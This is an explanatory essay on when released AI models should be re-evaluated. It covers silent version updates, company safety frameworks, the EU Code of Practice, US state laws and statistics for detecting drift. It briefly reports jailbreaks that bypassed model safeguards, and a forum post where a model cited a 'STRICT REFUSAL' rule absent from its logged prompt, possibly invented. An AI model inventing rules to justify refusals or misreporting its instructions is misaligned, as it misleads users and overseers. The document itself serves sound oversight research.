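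GPT-5 shows how hard it can be to match a test result to a product. OpenAI's system card uses the names gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, but OpenAI's API, the interface through which other companies' software uses GPT-5, lists dated snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. According to Abraham and Bucknall, the card doesn't identify which snapshot produced the scores. OpenAI's usage policies apply to the whole service, so an auditor also can't tell which version of them applied to the tested model.

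Developers can also change the model behind a name without changing the name. DeepSeek's API has offered a model called deepseek-chat since May 2024, and over 19 months the name referred to ten successive releases. DeepSeek recorded these changes publicly, but other changes are harder to follow. Eight of the nine developers keep release notes, which mostly cover new models and prices. Only three or four developers (the paper gives both numbers) describe changes to an existing model's behavior.

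Better identification is technically possible. Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, labels each deployment with a hash, a code calculated from its contents. A tester who records the hash can later check whether the files have changed.

Hosting companies also make it less clear who should retest a model, because they can keep offering it after its developer has stopped and has less reason to test it. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on April 20, 2026, but Amazon's cloud service listed it until September 10. Cohere stopped offering one of its models 11 months before Amazon's end date for it.

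Outsiders could do some of this testing, but six of the nine developers have terms that restrict or may restrict benchmarking. Cohere explicitly prohibits it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have clauses about competing products that could plausibly cover it. In July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause, and the press reported that benchmarking was among Anthropic's concerns. Researchers still regularly publish tests of these companies' models, though the clauses may discourage some testing.

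One person assigned all the scores. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported them but did not score the developers independently, so how often two raters would agree is unknown. This matters most for questions of interpretation, such as whether a clause about competitors restricts benchmarking. The finding that no developer lets outsiders confirm what they are using is more reliable, because the researchers searched for counterexamples. But the Scorecard measures only what developers disclose, and some may retest old models without saying so.

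### Telling a changed system from a changed world

A second audit, *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, presented at ICML in 2026, reached a similar conclusion. It reviewed the public documentation of seven developers and six hosting companies. None provided everything an outsider would need to connect a published safety test to the system in use. The two audits probably cover many of the same companies, so they aren't fully independent.

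The ICML audit also included four small experiments on deployed systems. One repeated its tests over 30 days with deterministic settings, which should make a model give the same answer to the same prompt each time. Together, the experiments showed that behaviour can vary over time, between languages, between types of response and between services offering the same model. According to the paper, outsiders can't attribute these differences to a particular cause.

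Sending the same prompts again can still narrow down why a model's results changed. If the tester also grades the answers by the same rules and turns off web search, the change must come from the system or from chance, not from new topics or new standards. But the tester won't know whether the developer changed the weights, a filter, the system prompt or the routing.

New prompts make it harder to tell why a result changed. As with a new edition of a benchmark, the most direct way to separate the effect of the prompts from that of the system is to run the old system on the new prompts. A developer can keep the old system for this purpose, but an outsider can run it only if the old snapshot is still available. Only five of the nine developers in the Scorecard document a way to select a snapshot that won't change. Even when the old snapshot is available, the developer may have changed the filters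 around it.

*RADE* (2026), a proposal for managing deployed language models, recommends testing each update on both a fixed set of prompts and a fresh set that reflects new conditions. For the fixed set, it suggests measuring how often the type of outcome changes:

D = Pr[ g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x) ]

Here x is a prompt, and g_t(x) is what version t of the system does with it, such as answering, refusing or passing the request to a person. D is the share of prompts for which the next version does something different.

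This can reveal changes that don't show up in the overall refusal rate. If an update makes a system answer 30 of 1,000 prompts that it used to refuse, and refuse 30 that it used to answer, the refusal rate stays the same, but D is 6%. Testers can then inspect those 60 prompts, since some of the changes may be improvements. D doesn't count cases where the system answers both times but the second answer is more harmful, so *RADE* recommends also scoring the content. Testers should also run the same version twice, because random variation can make D greater than zero even without an update.

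Asking the model why it refused doesn't solve the problem either. *The name is not the model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes sending requests to a model by two routes. On one route, about one in ten refusals cited a numbered "STRICT REFUSAL" rule that was not in the logged system prompt, while no refusals on the other route did. The model may have invented the rule, or a hidden part of the service may have added it, and the user could not tell which.

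### What the companies promise

Some companies state in their safety frameworks when they will reassess a model. Anthropic's main current document is its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and OpenAI's are its *Frontier Governance Framework* and its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). For Google, Meta and xAI, the table gives the practice that Abraham and Bucknall recorded.

| Company | Interval or trigger | Does it cover unchanged models? |
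|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, scaling policy | A risk report every three to six months, plus extra analysis for significantly more capable models | Yes, but the report doesn't have to include new tests |
| OpenAI, governance framework | A decision every six months on whether to update the report on its most capable models, and an update if something materially undermines the case for accepting the risks | Partly: the six-monthly update is unnecessary if capabilities haven't materially changed |
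| OpenAI, preparedness framework | New or updated deployments that might reach a new risk threshold | Only if the conditions of deployment change significantly |
| Google, Meta and xAI | New tests at major releases | This practice alone doesn't cover them |

Anthropic's promise is the broadest. Each risk report must cover every model that was publicly deployed on a date no more than 30 days before publication. It must describe the evidence about each model's capabilities and behaviour, the safeguards in place and the remaining risk. Anthropic therefore has to reconsider old models that are still deployed, but it can rely on old test results and assess similar models as a group. It has published its first report under this system.

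Under the same policy, Anthropic commits to using red-teaming, bug bounties and threat intelligence to keep assessing whether jailbreaks can defeat its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. This comes closest to continuous retesting, but the policy covers only catastrophic risks, so it sets no schedule for retesting how Claude handles emotional support, new slurs or voting deadlines.

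Anthropic once had a fixed interval for tests as well. According to its policy history (Anthropic, 2026), it found in October 2024 that it had completed its latest evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. It extended the interval to six months, saying that rushing would lower the quality of the tests. More time may well produce better tests, but jailbreaks can appear within days. The current policy, rewritten in February 2026, sets an interval for risk reports instead.

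In its six-monthly decision, OpenAI won't consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, even if its users and attackers have. This exception matters for frozen models. OpenAI also makes exceptions if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's code of practice.

A separate rule partly fills this gap. OpenAI says it will carry out a new risk assessment and update the report as appropriate if it has reason to believe that the basis for accepting the risks no longer holds, such as after a serious incident or a change in how people use the model that materially increases risk. This rule depends on someone noticing the change. Under the framework, OpenAI also "may from time to time" run lighter tests at suitable moments, which leaves the decision to the company. These rules for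 updating reports apply only to models covered by the EU AI Act.

OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework lists triggers for testing existing models, such as letting customers fine-tune them or adding major features. It also says OpenAI will watch for better ways to draw out a model's abilities and reassess its tests as needed. This could cover a frozen model that becomes more capable with new tools, but the framework doesn't say when OpenAI must check for this. OpenAI was rewriting the document in August 2026 after GPT-6 Astra came close to its critical threshold for cyberattacks, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

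Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, rated the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria based partly on practice in aviation and nuclear power. They explain that safeguards may need updating even if a model's capabilities don't change. The median score in their risk treatment category, which includes continuous monitoring, was 21%, and a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%.

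Overall scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere. Cohere came second on the Silent Updates Scorecard, so a company can document its model versions fairly well while promising little about managing severe risks. Stelling and colleagues also criticise phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", which make it hard to tell whether a company has kept a promise. They rated the frameworks in December 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its policy, and did not assess what the companies did in practice.

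### Older models in new system cards

Developers return to older models when they need a baseline for a new one. Abraham and Bucknall note that Google compared Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3 Pro, and Meta compared Llama 4 with Llama 3.3. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking did better than previous models on tests with simulated mental health conversations. These comparisons give users of the older model a more recent result if the developer runs that model on a new test, but not if it only copies an old score into the new model's card.

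In its October 2025 addendum on sensitive conversations, OpenAI reports running the unchanged August 15 version of GPT-5 Instant on its new tests of emotional reliance and mental health. OpenAI says it created these tests for the launch of the October 3 version, so the retest of the older model was a by-product of an update.

The addendum also shows why a developer should repeat tests unrelated to an update's purpose. The update made GPT-5 much safer in emotional conversations, but it may also have made the model slightly less reliable on facts. OpenAI reports that accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 factual questions, fell from 46% to 44% between the two versions, while the rate of made-up answers rose from 49% to 52%. If OpenAI used all the questions, chance could explain the fall in accuracy but probably not the rise in made-up answers.

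A model can be hard to track from one system card to the next because its name or the test may change. The original GPT-5 card refers to gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, while the addendum calls its baseline gpt-5-aug-15. SimpleQA's questions are fixed, but readers can't assume that the two cards describe the same model snapshot.

GPT-5.5's name stayed the same, but the test changed. As described earlier, GPT-5.6 Sol's forecast harassment rate looked much lower than GPT-5.5's until OpenAI ran both models through the same revised simulation.

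A shared test can still favour the newer model if the developer builds it from the older model's mistakes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) includes challenging prompts based on cases where existing models fell short. Suppose two equally safe models each fail on 10 of 1,000 prompts, with only 5 of them in common. If both models repeated their answers on a test made from the older model's 10 failures, the older model would score 0% and the newer model 50%. The developer could avoid this by including prompts that it chose without looking at either model's answers.

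Retesting for a new system card also depends on when the developer releases a new model. The developer may test a model again when its successor comes out, then leave it out of later cards while some customers still use it. A public page with up-to-date results for every available model would help those customers.

In May 2025, OpenAI launched its *Safety evaluations hub* (2025), which lets readers compare several models on tests of disallowed content, jailbreaks, factual errors and conflicting instructions. OpenAI explains that system cards describe a model at launch, while the hub allows it to share results "on an ongoing basis". Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* also says the page is expected to receive regular updates.

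But when OpenAI published the hub on May 14, 2025, it promised only periodic updates, without a schedule. It did not say whether it would retest older models or keep the scores from their system cards. OpenAI also said it regularly changes its testing methods as old tests become too easy and new risks emerge. Without a date and a test version beside each score, readers can't tell whether an old model's score describes its behavior now or at launch.

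## When should a released model be assessed again?

Companies mostly decide for themselves when to retest a released model, but some governments now have rules for this, and researchers have proposed more precise ones. A rule can require a new assessment at fixed intervals or after a particular event, such as a serious incident. A frozen model doesn't change, so a useful rule has to respond to changes in the world around it.

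### The EU Code of Practice

The most detailed rules are in the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which independent experts wrote to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act. The chapter covers only the most advanced models, those the Act treats as posing "systemic risk". The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that signing is voluntary, but developers who don't sign must show by other means that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Mistral have signed the code, and xAI has signed only this chapter. Meta and DeepSeek are not listed as signatories.

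Measure 1.2 of the Code calls for lighter tests throughout a model's life at "appropriate trigger points". Developers choose these points and justify them in their safety frameworks. They can define them by time, user access or the amount of computation the model uses, among other things. For example, a developer could promise an automated test every month or each time the number of users doubles, but the Code requires neither.

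Under Measure 7.2, a developer must explain to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, why a model's risks are acceptable. The developer must also state the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which that justification would no longer hold. One such condition might be that a universal jailbreak becomes publicly available.

Measure 7.6 requires an updated report if the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. The Code gives five examples of such grounds:

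- One of the conditions that the developer listed in advance has occurred.
- The model's capabilities, propensities (how it tends to behave) or affordances (what its tools, computing power and setting allow it to do) have changed.
- People use the model differently, or developers have built it into different systems.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
- Developments "materially undermine the external validity" of the evaluations, greatly improve evaluation methods or otherwise suggest that the assessment is wrong.

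An update requires a full new risk assessment, although the developer can reuse the parts that still apply. The third and fifth grounds can apply even if the model hasn't changed. But the Code doesn't define "materially", and it allows a "reasonable amount of time" for the update. However, if the developer triggers an update by deliberately changing the model, it must finish the assessment before releasing the change.

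Developers must also update the report at least every six months for their most capable models. The exceptions are similar to those in OpenAI's governance framework, and one applies if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed. That exception could cover a frozen model indefinitely. Only the event triggers could then force a new report, and they depend on the developer noticing a change.

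A regulator could dispute this reading. An appendix on "model affordances and other systemic risk sources" lists the number of users and the number, capacity and motivation of malicious actors. The regulator could argue that growth in either changes the model's affordances, so the exception no longer applies. But the appendix doesn't separate affordances from the other sources of risk, and having more users is not an affordance in the usual sense.

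The Code also requires developers to review their safety frameworks at least every 12 months, taking into account how people use their models and how that use may change over the next year. The requirement applies to frozen models too, but the review covers procedures and doesn't have to include new tests.

The Code always covers four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers must also consider other risks, including those to public mental health and democratic processes, but the rules apply to these only if the developer identifies them as systemic. A rise in emotional conversations might qualify, but a few new slurs probably would not.

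It is still uncertain how strictly the AI Office will interpret these measures. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026, and developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office has relied mainly on discussions with companies and expects to use formal powers when discussions aren't enough.

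### State laws in the United States

California's law on advanced models, *SB 53* (2025), doesn't require developers to retest an unchanged model, and the laws in New York and Illinois largely follow it. SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, comply with it and review it at least once a year. They must also publish new risk summaries when they release a new or "substantially modified" model. Developers explain in their frameworks how they decide which modifications are substantial.

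The law's most frequent scheduled duty is for developers to send the state, every three months by default, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. For public use, the law relies more on incident reports, which developers must file within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Developers must comply with their published frameworks, so a promise in a framework to retest old models on a schedule would become legally binding. This makes such promises more credible, but it may also discourage companies from making them.

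California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This definition excludes wrong voting deadlines, most failures in emotional conversations, and information that is publicly available in similar form from a source other than an AI model. The law therefore allows for a change in h after release, since an answer that counts as a catastrophic risk on release day could stop counting once someone publishes the same information elsewhere.

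New York amended its RAISE Act in March 2026 to align it with California's law. The amendments take effect on January 1, 2027, and give the state's financial regulator broad power to write further rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The framework must be reviewed at least once a year, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that developers must report incidents within 72 hours, but that the final law leaves out third-party audits.

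Illinois requires independent audits, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. The audit and framework duties begin on January 1, 2028, a year after the rest of the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the May version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), the auditor checks each year whether the developer has complied with the rules and how good its internal controls are, but doesn't have to test the model. A developer could therefore pass without ever retesting an unchanged model, unless it had committed to retesting in its framework.

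### A proposal for three kinds of trigger

Words such as "material" and "substantial" leave a lot to a developer's judgement. In their study of silent updates, Abraham and Bucknall propose more measurable triggers, each with its own consequence:

- **Capability.** A change to the system shifts its benchmark scores beyond a threshold, significantly alters what it refuses on a fixed set of safety prompts or gives it a new dangerous capability. The developer must then carry out a full re-evaluation.
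- **Drift.** The system's answers to a large, fixed set of prompts change by more than a threshold. The developer must then update its documentation.
- **Component.** The developer changes a part of the system, such as the system prompt, a filter, the routing or the computation allowed per answer. It must then disclose the change within a set time.

These triggers would reveal many updates that now go unannounced, but they can miss changes in how people use the model. In the worked example from the first section, the failure rate triples as emotional-support prompts rise from 2% to 10% of use and new attacks from 0.1% to 1%. No trigger fires, because the model, its surroundings and its answers to the fixed prompts all stay the same.

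The table compares the proposal with the example grounds in the EU Code, which apply only if the change is material to a systemic risk.

| Change | Most relevant ground in the EU Code | Would the three-part proposal catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| More emotional conversations | Changed use | No |
| A harmless word becomes a slur | Reduced external validity | No |
| Someone discovers a new jailbreak | Reduced external validity, or an incident | No, unless testers add it to their prompts |
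| Attackers build better tools for the model | Changed affordances | No |
| Web pages change | Reduced external validity | Perhaps, if the test includes search |
| The developer changes a filter | Changed integration into a system | Yes |

The proposal was designed to address silent updates, so it misses changes in the outside world. The EU Code covers more of these changes but doesn't specify how large they must be to require reassessment. Adding a fourth trigger, for changes in the mix of requests, would fill part of the gap.

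Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that developers might optimise their systems for the fixed prompts, and suggest rotating them or letting qualified outsiders use private ones. Drawing the new prompts from recent conversations would also help testers notice changes in how people use the model. The proposal leaves open how to set the thresholds. It works best for models that developers host themselves, since anyone can modify a model with downloadable weights. Abraham and Bucknall expect developers to resist parts of the proposal because of the extra cost and scrutiny, but note that aviation and medical devices already have formal rules for disclosing and re-evaluating changes.

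### Why benchmark developers rarely update their tests

A trigger for reassessment achieves little if the developer has only an old test to run. Repeating the release-day test on a frozen model, with the same grading, will mostly reproduce the original score. Yet when Li and colleagues interviewed five benchmark developers between November 2025 and January 2026, four had never updated their benchmarks.

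One developer had planned to update his benchmark but lost the incentive because he never found out whether anyone was using it, even though he had put it on Hugging Face and presented it at a conference. Another said that updates require new data, which is hard to get in his field, mental health. His original benchmark had taken several training sessions and rounds of labelling because even clinicians struggled to agree on what counted as harm. If professional standards changed, he might have to repeat much of that work. Only one developer regularly updates his benchmark, and he treats the work as an ongoing commitment.

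People who worked in industry said their companies don't use published benchmarks for safety evaluations. The companies rely on attack testing, user logs and feedback, and one person described a system that "constantly adapts". Companies may therefore keep up with changes in use better than public benchmarks suggest, but outsiders can't check this because companies rarely share their internal tests.

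Benchmarks lack the version numbers and notices that warn software users when a package is out of date, so researchers may keep using a benchmark long after it has lost validity. Li and colleagues call for shared standards on when to update or retire a benchmark. Possible conditions include concept shift, a systematic gap between the test prompts and real ones, and saturation, where nearly every model scores so well that the test no longer distinguishes between them. They also suggest that a body such as NIST could tell developers how people use their benchmarks.

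The interviews help explain why people neglect benchmarks, but they can't show how common the problem is, because there were five participants, recruited mainly through the researchers' contacts and social media.

### How much data it takes to notice a change

A developer can check for some changes without new tests by reweighting its old results to match the new mix of prompts. In the worked example, this gave the new failure rate of 0.489%. If the developer sorted a sample of 1,000 recent prompts by kind and knew the exact failure rate for each kind, the estimate would have a margin of error of about 0.13 percentage points. Judging the answers in 1,000 conversations instead would give a margin of about 0.43 points.

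Reweighting misses changes within each kind. If the failure rate for emotional support had also risen from 2% to 4%, the true total would be 0.689%, but the estimate would still be 0.489%.

A developer that doesn't know the failure rate for each kind can calculate an upper limit on the change from the two mixes alone. The limit is the total variation distance, the share of prompts that would have to switch to another kind to turn the old mix into the new one:

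|R_t − R_0| ≤ ½ × Σ |new share − old share|

The Σ adds up the differences for all kinds of prompt. In the example, the shares of ordinary, emotional-support and attack prompts changed by 8.9, 8 and 0.9 points, so the limit is ½ × (8.9 + 8 + 0.9) = 8.9 percentage points. The failure rate would rise by that much only if the model never failed on the kinds of prompt that lost share and always failed on the kinds that gained it. Like reweighting, the limit assumes that the failure rate within each kind stays the same.

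The limit is about 27 times the actual increase of 0.33 points, so it is useless for rare failures. It gives all shifts equal weight, although the 0.9-point rise in attacks added more failures than the 8-point rise in emotional support. If the failure rate for every kind of prompt were known to be between 0.1% and 20%, the limit would fall to about 1.8 points, still more than five times the actual increase. Any trigger based only on how much recent prompts differ from old ones has the same problem.

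The most direct approach is to judge random samples of conversations from two periods and compare the failure rates. The standard formula for the number of conversations needed in each period is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The value 1.96 sets a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real. The formula also works for shares of use.

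| Change to detect | Sample needed in each period |
|---|---|
| Emotional support rises from 2% to 10% of use | About 135 prompts, sorted by kind |
| New attacks rise from 0.1% to 1% of use | About 1,100 prompts, sorted by kind |
| Overall failure rate rises from 0.158% to 0.489% | About 4,600 conversations, with answers judged |
| Overall failure rate rises by half, from 0.158% to 0.237% | About 50,000 conversations, with answers judged |
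| A rare failure rises from 1 to 3 per 100,000 | About 785,000 conversations, with answers judged |

These figures are approximate, especially where failures are few. The 4,600 conversations from each period would contain about 7 failures in the first and 22 in the second. Grader errors increase the number of conversations needed. If the grader wrongly flagged one acceptable answer in 200, the developer would need about 12,000 conversations from each period instead of 4,600.

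Detecting a change in the mix of prompts therefore takes much less data than detecting the resulting change in failures. The developer can then judge answers mainly in the riskiest kinds of conversation. Detecting a rise in the failure rate from 2% to 4% within emotional support takes about 1,100 emotional-support conversations in each period. Detecting the same rise through the overall failure rate, with the later mix of prompts, would take about 23,000 conversations.

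None of these samples will reveal a change in standards if the grader still applies the old standards. Sorting prompts by kind also won't catch a new attack that looks like an ordinary request.

### Fixed intervals or event triggers

Assessments at fixed intervals don't depend on anyone noticing a change or agreeing that it matters, but they can come late. If changes occur at random times, assessments held every six months begin an average of three months after a change, and the tests then take more time. The EU Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risks, so a developer that ran full evaluations every month would be testing almost constantly. Anthropic extended its interval from three months to six to avoid rushing its tests.

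Event triggers can be faster, and they avoid repeating full tests when nothing has changed. But they require continuous monitoring, and the developer has a commercial reason to decide that a change isn't material. Waiting for a serious incident also delays reassessment until someone has been harmed, though the Code partly addresses this by including near misses.

A sensible compromise is to run quick checks often and a full assessment when they show a problem. In the worked example, the developer could state before release that it considers the risk acceptable while the estimated failure rate stays below 0.3%. This would be a numerical version of the kind of condition that Measure 7.2 requires. Each month, the developer would classify a sample of prompts and recalculate the estimated rate. If the mix changed steadily, the estimate would pass 0.3% when emotional support reached about 5.4%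 of use and new attacks about 0.5%, less than halfway through the shift.

Frequent checks also produce more false alarms. Twelve independent monthly checks, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, would have a 46% chance of producing at least one in a year. The developer could confirm each alarm with a second sample before starting a full assessment.

The right schedule also depends on what is likely to change. The bypass of Claude Fable 5's safeguards came to light within three days of release, so even monthly tests of known attacks would have been too slow, and continuous attack testing or bug bounties make more sense. Election rules often change on dates known in advance, so a developer could test the model's answers about voting before each election and check the answer key when a temporary law such as Arizona's expires.

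Users usually can't tell whether any of this has happened. Under the EU Code, developers send full reports to the AI Office but have to publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. *Model risk management principles for banks*, from the UK's bank supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority, lists the date of a model's last validation and the frequency of future validation among the details to record. AI developers could publish the same information beside each safety score.
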